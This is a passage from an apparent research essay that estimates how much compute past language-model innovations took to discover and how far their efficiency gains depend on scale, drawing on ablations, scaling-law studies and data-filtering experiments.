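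The team first tested this on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Only about an eighth of the expert parameters were active for any token, so each run probably took around 2 × 10^20 FLOP. About ten such runs would fit under the GPT-2 cap. Dai and colleagues then trained a version with 16 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and made a preliminary attempt at 145 billion parameters. The catalogue's 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP must come mostly from these later runs, which confirmed that the idea still worked in bigger models. Someone who only wanted a better small model would not have needed the later runs.

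The catalogue also leaves out all work done after pretraining, and innovations that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not published. These companies often work at the largest scales, so their unpublished innovations may have taken more compute than the published ones.

### How much researchers could have saved

According to Barnett, researchers used at least as much compute as the totals show, but they may have needed less. People with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for other kinds of innovation that take less compute to develop and are more useful for small models.

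Some of the papers clearly used more compute than the discovery required. Thirteen of the innovations leave the result of the calculation unchanged, yet five of the papers that introduced them still report substantial training. The FlashAttention paper used 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the paper on tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a network among several chips, used 7 × 10^22. These runs made the papers more convincing, but a team that didn't need to convince others could have skipped most of them.

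It is harder to say how much compute Chinchilla's finding required. The 2020 scaling law recommended too little text for large models: with ten times more compute, developers were to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier experiments' use of the same learning-rate schedule for every model, regardless of how long it trained, which made training on less text look worse than it was. A careful researcher could have corrected this flaw with little compute, and in a direct comparison at 10^21 FLOP, the model size chosen by the new rule already performed clearly better. But the new study also used much larger models, and it found a slight curve in the results that made small runs a less reliable guide to large ones. A small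 compute budget might therefore have been enough to show that the old rule was wrong, but not to establish the new one.

Researchers would probably have missed the benefit of multi-token prediction if they had saved compute by testing it only on small models. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of computer code. The smaller models did worse at programming than ordinary ones, while the larger ones did better. At 13 billion parameters, models trained with the new method solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another. Gloeckle and colleagues think researchers had largely overlooked the method because it helps only large models. A group that could train only small models would have had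 good reason to reject it, and would have lost little by doing so because it didn't help models of that size.

Of the 23 innovations that change the calculation, nine fit under the GPT-2 cap at their published compute. If failed attempts made the true compute ten times higher for every innovation, six would still fit, and if they made it a hundred times higher, three would. If researchers could have managed with a tenth of the published compute, 13 would fit, and with a hundredth, all but multi-token prediction would. Nobody knows which correction is closer to the truth, and it surely differs between innovations. Still, a few important discoveries fit within the cap even under quite pessimistic assumptions. The Transformer, for example, would only just reach the cap if it had taken 50 times its published compute.

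### What the innovations were worth

The cap analysis gives every entry the same weight, though some are much more valuable than others and a few are hardly separate ideas. Multi-token prediction appears twice, once for the original paper and once for DeepSeek's version. A method for training models to fill in missing text also appears twice.

Barnett suggests that future work should compare the compute used to develop an innovation with its compute-equivalent gain. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated gains for several well-known methods, including three in the table above: 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 1.7-fold for rotary embeddings, and 1 (no gain) for FlashAttention. Yet the published experiments for rotary embeddings used more than twice as much compute as those for the Transformer, and FlashAttention's used 15 times as much. The estimates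 are crude. For instance, the one for rotary embeddings comes from a 65-million-parameter model that did about as well as a 110-million-parameter one after the same number of training steps, and Sanderson and colleagues could not adjust their estimates for differences in training data. But these errors are unlikely to reverse the order of the gains.

DeepSeekMoE also suggests that an innovation can take a lot of compute to develop without bringing a large gain. Its published experiments took about 3,000 times as much compute as those behind the Transformer. The improvement was useful, with a 2-billion-parameter model matching an older mixture-of-experts design that used 1.5 times as much computation in its experts.

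Gundlach and colleagues also find that the innovations are very unequal in value. They estimate that the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and most of that comes from the Transformer. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed the Transformer but not the full set of Chinchilla experiments. Weighted by value, the cap would therefore have preserved much more than half of the progress, but almost entirely because of the Transformer. This one example shows that small experiments can produce a major advance, but it gives very little idea of how often they do.

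## Training experiments on whether gains grow with scale

The Transformer's share of past progress depends on the size of the training runs used to compare it with older designs. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs side by side to find out which innovations accounted for the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Their models were tiny by current standards. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, so a small group with old hardware could repeat the study.

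### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped individual components for alternatives, tried several learning rates for each version, and recorded the compute each needed to reach an error of 5.3, the lowest value that every version could reach. A modern Transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP to reach that error.

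| Newer component | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer's calculation | Normalizing them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary embeddings | The original Transformer's way of marking word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a rule for how strongly units respond to their input | GeLU, an earlier rule | 1.17 |
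| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Recent learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method tended to report larger gains than later papers that included it only for comparison.

The gains also overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate ones. Gundlach and colleagues built an older-style Transformer by reverting the activation function, the normalization, the method of encoding word order and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold efficiency gain for the modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. From the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.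 One likely reason is that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so putting a single old part into it does more harm than that part did in its original setting.

The evidence that the four later changes overlap is weaker than it looks. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times more efficient than the older one, not far short of the predicted 3.55. For the step from the LSTM, the same comparison gave a 5.9-fold gain, still well below 21.7.

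Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models, even with generous allowances for innovations they had not tested. To explain more, they had to look at whether the gains grew with scale.

### LSTMs and Transformers at increasing sizes

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time. It updates a fixed-size memory at every step, so any information it uses later has to fit in that memory. A Transformer uses attention to draw directly on every earlier token in the passage. It can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits GPUs.

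Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size on text from the web, and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute. The error above the floor fell as compute increased, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. By the formula for scale-dependent gains, the modern Transformer's advantage grows about 1.9-fold over the LSTM, but only about 1.1-fold over the older-style Transformer, with each tenfold increase in the compute of the model it is compared with. The four later refinements therefore give nearly the same gain at any size, while the switch to Transformers gives a much larger gain in larger runs.

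Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The other changes give a combined gain of about 2.7-fold, including a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models that Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers and assumed to be constant.

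This leaves a factor of about 6.5 in the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained. It might come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations. Explaining it would not prove much, because the 22,000-fold estimate is so uncertain.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version, from November 2025, gave 6,930-fold for 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2025. Some commentary, including an analysis by Forethought, still quotes the earlier figures.

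### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues assume that a leading model of 2023 used roughly 10^22. The Transformer's curve therefore has to hold over a further five orders of magnitude. An LSTM needing 3,360 times as much compute would take more than 10^25 FLOP, so the LSTM's curve has to hold for about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest one they trained, which nobody is likely to test.

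Small inaccuracies in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. With the error at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed only the exponent in the formula, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second range overstates the uncertainty because it includes curves that no longer match the experiments, but even in the first range, the highest estimate is more than 70 times the lowest.

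There is much stronger evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than there is for how large it becomes. The advantage was already growing within the tested range. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.28 times more efficient at an error of 5.3 and 26 times more efficient at 4.4.

The other main worry is that the LSTM may have been tuned less well than the Transformer. The Transformer's fitted exponent agrees with those in some other studies, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale, and it took the field years to learn how to scale Transformers well. They did make a reasonable effort to tune the LSTM. They searched for its best learning rate separately and turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Turning it off cut the error of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two layers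 instead of one, but this did worse at every size.

Some choices in the experiment may still have held the LSTM back. During training, its error signal went back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from connections across 128. But 128 tokens is a short passage, and the Transformer's direct access to earlier text probably helps more in longer ones. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

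Gundlach and colleagues cite work on speech models in which Transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs. But another study they cite compared several designs, including a mixture of Transformer and LSTM, and found little difference in how quickly error fell with more data.

### A scaling rule that was wrong for large models

The second scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla experiments' correction to the 2020 scaling law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. The 2020 law recommended too little text for large models. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the corrected law was true and calculated how much compute someone would waste by following the old one. They did not train models to measure the difference.

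The old rule gives a model with N parameters and D tokens of text, where C is training compute:

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

At 10^23 FLOP, this means training a model with about 220 billion parameters on about 75 billion tokens. The corrected law, in the form Gundlach and colleagues use, gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

At about 10^19 FLOP, the two rules are equally good. Above that, the old rule becomes steadily worse. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, correcting the old rule brings a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. The correction also brings a gain of about 2.6 at the bottom of the range, 10^16 FLOP, where the old rule recommends too small a model.

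The rule therefore looked fine in moderate-sized experiments but misled people who used it to plan much larger runs. Hoffmann's team blamed the learning-rate schedule, and later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite found other causes, including the small size of the models. Kaplan's team had also left out the parameters that represent individual tokens, which make up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one. And they had given every run the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually, so it took up too much of the short runs.

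A small group might have little reason to suspect such mistakes, because at 10^19 FLOP the old rule costs almost nothing.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the baseline

When gains vary with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with about four times as much compute each time, and discovers nothing new. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at the twofold value Gundlach and colleagues assume, so measured progress is zero. But its gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year in the first version of their paper, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger.

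Some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from one idea becoming more valuable as companies spent more. Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate the efficiency gain if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025. The gain falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and efficiency's doubling time rises from about seven months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, so a group that already had the Transformer would have gained far less.

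Comparisons among more recent models give mixed results. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across developers raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold while the compute behind leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Methods specific to particular developers also made a difference of up to 61-fold in the compute needed to reach the same capability.

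*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a much larger figure for a fixed and fairly modest target, matching GPT-2's error. It attributes a 700-fold fall in the required training time between 2019 and 2026 to better algorithms. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of that gain can come from replacing the LSTM.

This is hard to reconcile with a total gain of about 2.7-fold from everything except the two scale-dependent changes. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, may explain part of the difference. Faster software may too, because the 700-fold figure refers to training time and could include better use of the chips. The difference in scale may also matter, since GPT-2 took about 10,000 times as much compute as the largest model in their experiments. Even so, the 700-fold figure is a good reason to doubt that their ablations captured most of the progress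 available to people training models of modest size.

### Two sizes of a small GPT

In a simpler test, Sanderson and colleagues trained versions of nanoGPT, a compact open-source copy of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They measured a method's gain by how many steps it needed to match the final error of a plain model of the same size.

They expected layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention to help at any scale, but expected multi-query attention and sparse attention to need more compute before they helped. Attention normally runs several searches through the earlier tokens in parallel, each with its own stored information. In multi-query attention, the searches share that information, which saves memory when the finished model generates text. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, which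 saves computation on long passages.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Normalization and rotary embeddings helped at both model sizes, while the last two methods hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for dividing innovations into those that depend on compute and those that do not. They conclude that limits on hardware would not stop progress, because the methods that do not depend on compute would still work.

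The results only loosely fit that division. The supposedly independent methods lost about half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, they would soon provide little benefit, though two sizes are far too few to establish a trend. Training also stopped after the same number of steps for both models, long before they had finished improving, so the larger one was further from its best result.

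The numbers for the larger model are also inconsistent. Its lowest error was 3.542 in the plain version and 3.418 with sparse attention. A method that beats the plain model's error within the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain for sparse attention is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem, with an error of 3.535 and a reported gain of 0.93. If the errors are right, sparse attention seriously hurt the small model but helped the larger one, which would be stronger evidence that gains depend on scale than Sanderson and colleagues present.

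The FlashAttention result gives a rough idea of the noise. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, so it should not change the error, yet the larger model's error was 0.010 lower with it. Multi-query attention made a smaller difference than that.

The study disagrees with Gundlach and colleagues on one point, finding that the gains from the three methods hardly overlapped. For the smaller model, multiplying the three separate gains predicts 3.65, and the methods together achieved 3.48. For the larger model, the same calculation predicts 1.92, and the measured gain was 1.80. Whether improvements combine well probably depends on which ones a researcher combines and what model they start from.

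### Mixture-of-experts gains that grow

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give the same twofold gain at every scale. Studies of these designs over a wider range of compute suggest that the gain is more than twofold and grows with scale.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They varied the share of experts active for each token and the size of each expert, and compared these models with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. They first searched for good learning rates and batch sizes for both kinds of model, which makes the comparison fairer than many. Across budgets from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the gain over dense models rose as the share of active experts fell and as compute increased.

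Their fitted formula predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP, and nearly threefold at 10^18 FLOP, for a design that activates about 3% of its experts. The predicted gain grows by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. A group limited to small runs would therefore still get a good part of the benefit.

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It slightly outperformed the dense model, which had 6.1 billion parameters and needed about seven times as much compute. This single comparison is good evidence that the gain was about sevenfold at that scale, but it cannot confirm how fast the gain grows with scale.

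Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, used over 100 training runs and estimated even larger gains. They put the gain at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP and, by extrapolation, at above 40-fold beyond 10^25. The two teams agree that the gain grows with scale, but their estimates of its size differ widely. At 10^20 FLOP, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a gain of between four- and fivefold for the design above.

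A 2022 study had found the opposite trend, with mixture-of-experts models more efficient only up to a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this partly to the study's fixed training set of 130 billion tokens, which gave the larger models too little text to learn from. Mixture-of-experts models need more text than dense ones. In the new fit, the part of their error that comes from limited text starts higher but falls faster as the amount of text grows, with an exponent of 0.147 compared with 0.127 for dense models. Choosing the amount of text separately for each model reversed the earlier conclusion. The 2022 study had also kept every expert at the standard size, which Krajewski and colleagues found was almost never the best choice.

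A gain can also be large without growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly lowers the error curve without changing its slope.

### Optimizer gains that may shrink

An optimizer is the procedure that updates a model's parameters during training. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, although many papers have claimed that a new optimizer is up to twice as fast.

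In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. On models of up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating this until results barely improved. They found that many of the claimed speed-ups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW about twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

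Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimizer was more than about 1.4 times faster than a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, treat each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each parameter separately. Their advantage fell from about 1.4-fold in the smallest models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. Using a fitted scaling law, the researchers predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. But the advantage grew when models of the same size trained on more text, so the effect of scale depended on whether model size or the amount of text increased.

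In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that the advantage shrinks with model size. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used a version of the μP rules to adjust the learning rate for larger models and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these adjustments, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

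The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters, rather than simply copying settings from small models. However, the full search they describe for checking that formula used AdamW, so the newer optimizers may have been less well tuned at that size. Their 1.1-fold figure also comes from models trained on eight times the balanced amount of text, while Qiu and colleagues used the balanced amount.

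Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% change in error can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute, as large as the whole advantage in dispute. A slightly wrong learning rate could therefore make a gain appear to grow or shrink. This also applies to the LSTM comparison, although a 26-fold advantage is much harder to explain this way than a 1.4-fold one.

Optimizers are encouraging on either account for someone limited to small runs, because their gains, though modest, are at least as large in small models as in bigger ones.

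### Whether large runs were needed to notice the gains

A gain that grows with scale benefits larger companies more, but a small experiment may still be enough to discover it. At an error of 5.3, the Transformer was already 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM. It needed about 10^15 FLOP to reach that error, and the LSTM needed somewhat less than 10^16. One modern chip can do either computation in a few seconds. A researcher who built both models competently would have seen the difference at once, without knowing how large it would become.

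The fitted curves give rough numbers for Forethought's point that large runs make a good idea easier to notice, even when it is badly built. A first Transformer that wasted nine-tenths of its compute because of poor settings would lose to a well-tuned LSTM in the small test. At the compute of leading models in 2023, it would win by a factor of more than a hundred, if the extrapolation is even roughly right.

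Forethought also suggests thinking of improvements as a series of pools, each worth searching once training runs reach a certain size. Researchers would then have searched the pools for small runs most thoroughly, because almost anyone can afford runs of that size. This would be bad for a small group, which could not reach the newer pools, although it may still find some methods that help only small models.

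These measurements all cover pretraining error. There is no comparable evidence for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Forethought thinks that training models to reason step by step on problems with checkable answers has probably brought the largest single improvement in AI performance of recent years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though those models also use far more computation to answer each question.

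There are reasons to expect this method to work better at larger scale. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward it, and Forethought cites work in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger ones. But nobody has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute. Such a curve would be hard to produce because the gain also depends on the data and pretraining that came before. It would also require a good measure of how well models handle problems unlike those in their training, and Forethought knows of no clear public proposal for one.

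## Training experiments on better data against better model design

The comparisons of old and new designs held the training text fixed, but most measures of algorithmic progress also include gains from better text. To produce better text, researchers usually start with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. They extract the text, remove duplicates, filter out pages that look useless and decide how much to take from each source. This requires storage, ordinary processors and many comparisons between versions of the dataset, but rarely a new idea about how networks learn.

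Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3 does far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical. Beren admits to having little detailed evidence, but suggests getting some by training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

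Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* also tentatively attributes most of the gains to data. Training on other models' outputs is one of the most powerful ways to improve data, yet some estimates that try to exclude models trained this way still show very fast progress.

### Old and new models on old and new text

An experiment published in September 2026 was close to the one Beren had suggested. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one openly published model recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in optimizer, normalization and learning-rate schedule, among other things. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which has about a trillion tokens of English.

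The researchers trained models with different combinations of data and design, at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second could finish the largest of these runs in under three hours. Because the training text varied, the researchers could not fairly compare the models' errors on it, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a newer version matched an older one.

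| Improvement from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Text | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both together | 1.57 | About 15 |

If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44. The combined gain is only a third of that. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because the error range for the combined gain runs from about 11 to 20, while even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26.

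The researchers nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. But this result covers only one compute budget, and how much compute an improvement saves depends on how quickly scores rise at smaller budgets. The two effects on scores can therefore add together even if the compute savings do not multiply.

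One plausible reason for the shortfall is that the newer recipes help less in smaller runs. With the 2025 text, the 2019 model needs only about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the baseline. Switching to the 2025 model then cuts the compute needed by a further factor of about 1.25, instead of 3.7. Better text and better design may also correct some of the same weaknesses.

This makes it harder to say how much of the progress came from data. Upgrading the training data first gives a 12-fold gain from data and a 1.25-fold gain from the model, while upgrading the model first gives a 3.7-fold gain from the model and about a fourfold gain from data. Data contributes more in both cases, though only slightly more in the second. But the claim that it contributed more than three times as much depends on measuring each improvement separately.

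The researchers also urge caution because they tuned little apart from the peak learning rate and ran each combination in the full grid only once. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of that work was meant to stop large runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which helps little in a run of 10^19 FLOP.

A rough estimate from earlier in 2026 also puts data ahead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks into factors of 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster software and 6 from cheaper hardware. These are guesses by someone who says they have no expertise in training language models, so they add only a little support.

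### What counts as better text

Beren takes "high quality" to mean close to the tasks people want a model to do, which in practice often means close to the benchmarks. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They call the effect of data selection "advancement" if it lets a model reach a lower error than it otherwise ever could, and "acceleration" if it only gets the model to the same error sooner. They argue that advancement is possible only when the training text differs from the test in a way that selection can correct.

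Researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on seven kinds of text, and compared five methods of choosing the mixture with using equal shares. When the test also weighted the seven kinds equally, one method was well ahead partway through training, but by the end none was clearly better than equal shares. In another trial, the test used web text from a source that was not in the training set. All five methods stayed well ahead of equal shares, cutting perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) from 49 to about 40.

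The effect was even larger in mathematics. Wang and colleagues gave a 1.1-billion-parameter model further training on mathematical web pages. Without data selection, the model averaged 17% on eight benchmarks. Two methods that selected text resembling a set of worked problems raised the average to 27% and 31%. When the same methods selected text resembling typical web pages, the averages were 14% and 18%.

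This probably explains some of the 12-fold gain from text. For *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) filtered web pages with a classifier trained on examples of good text, including textbooks, AI-written educational text, and instructions with answers. Such text is likely to help with multiple-choice questions. The Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse in the September experiment than the older and smaller OpenWebText, though it might have done better on a test about patents.

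A group that knows what it wants a model to do can still benefit greatly from this kind of selection. Acceleration also helps, since a group short of compute will rarely train a model until it stops improving. But the 12-fold figure does not mean that models became 12 times more efficient at learning in general. It also cannot fill the gap in the accounting by Gundlach and colleagues, who measured error in predicting text, which this kind of targeting may barely reduce.

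### Why filtering helps less as compute grows

Forethought's example of a gain that shrinks with scale comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026). They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2% of the text. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

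A 15-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text did worse than models of the same size trained on four of the five filtered versions, and it showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on unfiltered text eventually did better than those trained on any of the filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the 330-million-parameter model after enough training, though it hurt the smallest model. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to handle bad text separately from good text, while in a small model the two interfere.

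One estimate is that training on all 240 trillion tokens in a version of Common Crawl would beat training on data from a standard filter only at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute the same source gives for the largest pretraining runs, so companies still have good reason to filter their data, and anyone with only a few chips has even more reason to do so.

However, unfiltered text overtakes filtered text much sooner when there is less text to start with. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, a model with a billion parameters did better after about ten passes if it was trained on unfiltered text. That takes roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or a week on one chip at full speed. A group with a vast archive and little compute should therefore filter heavily, but a group with a small archive may do better by keeping nearly everything and training for longer.

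*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions (2025)* found that heavy filtering can still improve a model when the filtered text runs short and has to be repeated. Up to ten passes through a strictly filtered dataset worked better than a single pass through a more loosely filtered one ten times its size, provided the researchers adjusted the weight decay. This is compatible with the results from Mohri and colleagues, who trained models on repeated passes through the unfiltered text as well.

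### The cost of finding better text

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements in training text look like ones automated researchers could find by training on different text and measuring the results. If so, progress on data better fits the view that gains come from experiments than the view that they come from ideas. Whether a small group can make this kind of progress then depends mainly on how large each experiment has to be.

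Some past searches were large. *The FineWeb Datasets (2024)* reports training more than 70 models with 1.7 billion parameters each, which took about 80,000 hours on H100 chips, or almost 14 months if run on eight of them. The filtering study by Mohri and colleagues took over 20,000 hours on the newer H200 chips, or about three and a half months on eight.

Wang, Fu and colleagues found a way to test training data with less compute. Training a billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 hours. They instead took a model that had almost finished training, mixed the candidate text into its last stage and measured the improvement, which took about 110 hours. The starting model had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would take about 13,000 hours at the same rate. A group that had to train it from scratch would need about 12 tests to make up for those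 hours, while a group with a suitable published model would save compute from the first test.

Small models can also often show which training data will work better for larger ones. *DataDecide* trained models on 25 collections of text and compared the collections in pairs. Ranking them by the results of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection for a billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs. One of these small runs takes around 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or four hours on one chip at full speed. Fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes did no better for the same compute. Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others, so a group would need to choose its benchmarks carefully.

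The 20% of choices that are wrong could still be serious mistakes, especially as close comparisons are easy to get wrong. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* describes a case in which a slight rise in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset, probably because the version with fewer duplicates suited a higher rate. The ranking can also change with the length of training. Wang, Fu and colleagues compared a broad collection of web text with an educational selection from it. The selection did better on one benchmark after 8 billion tokens, but after 380 billion the broad collection did better on several benchmarks, including that one.

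At least some recent gains can be found at modest scale. *FLUX (2026)* describes a new way of preparing web text. Models trained on the resulting data matched the score of models trained on an established dataset with 34% less compute, about a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. The saving was similar for models from 530 million to 3 billion parameters, so testing the smallest would have been enough to find it.

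AI systems are beginning to automate this search, as Greenblatt's remark would suggest. *Data Darwinism Part II (2026)* describes a program that inspects samples of text, proposes ways to clean them, and tests and refines these methods over several rounds. Models trained on text cleaned with the refined strategies scored 2.93 points higher on benchmarks than those trained on text cleaned with weaker ones. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation? (2026)* introduces a test of whether general-purpose AI agents can discover such strategies. People can follow the same procedure by hand, though they would try fewer strategies.

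### The limits of a fixed archive

A group that wanted to improve on existing datasets would need the raw text as well as the filtered result. For a run of 10^19 FLOP, the raw text would take up a little over a terabyte, at four characters per token. Such a run needs about 6 billion tokens, using the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so a group that kept only the best 2% of its archive would need 300 billion tokens to choose from. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the archive would have to be about 30 times larger. Filtering need not take many chips. Wang, Fu and colleagues report that a simple classifier can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors.

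A group can reuse the same archive for any number of experiments, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out. But the gains from filtering it are limited. Most of the collections in the September experiment were different selections from Common Crawl, and a filter that already discards 98% of the text can't get much stricter without leaving too little to train on. Forethought also argues that filtering only brings the average quality of the data closer to the best that humans have produced. Exceeding that level requires creating better data.

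Companies improve their training data partly by paying experts to write examples. A small group could write its own only in the subjects its members know. Another method is distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That saving is larger than the 12-fold gain from six years of better text, but distillation requires that the stronger model already exist and be available.

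## What small teams have found on a few chips

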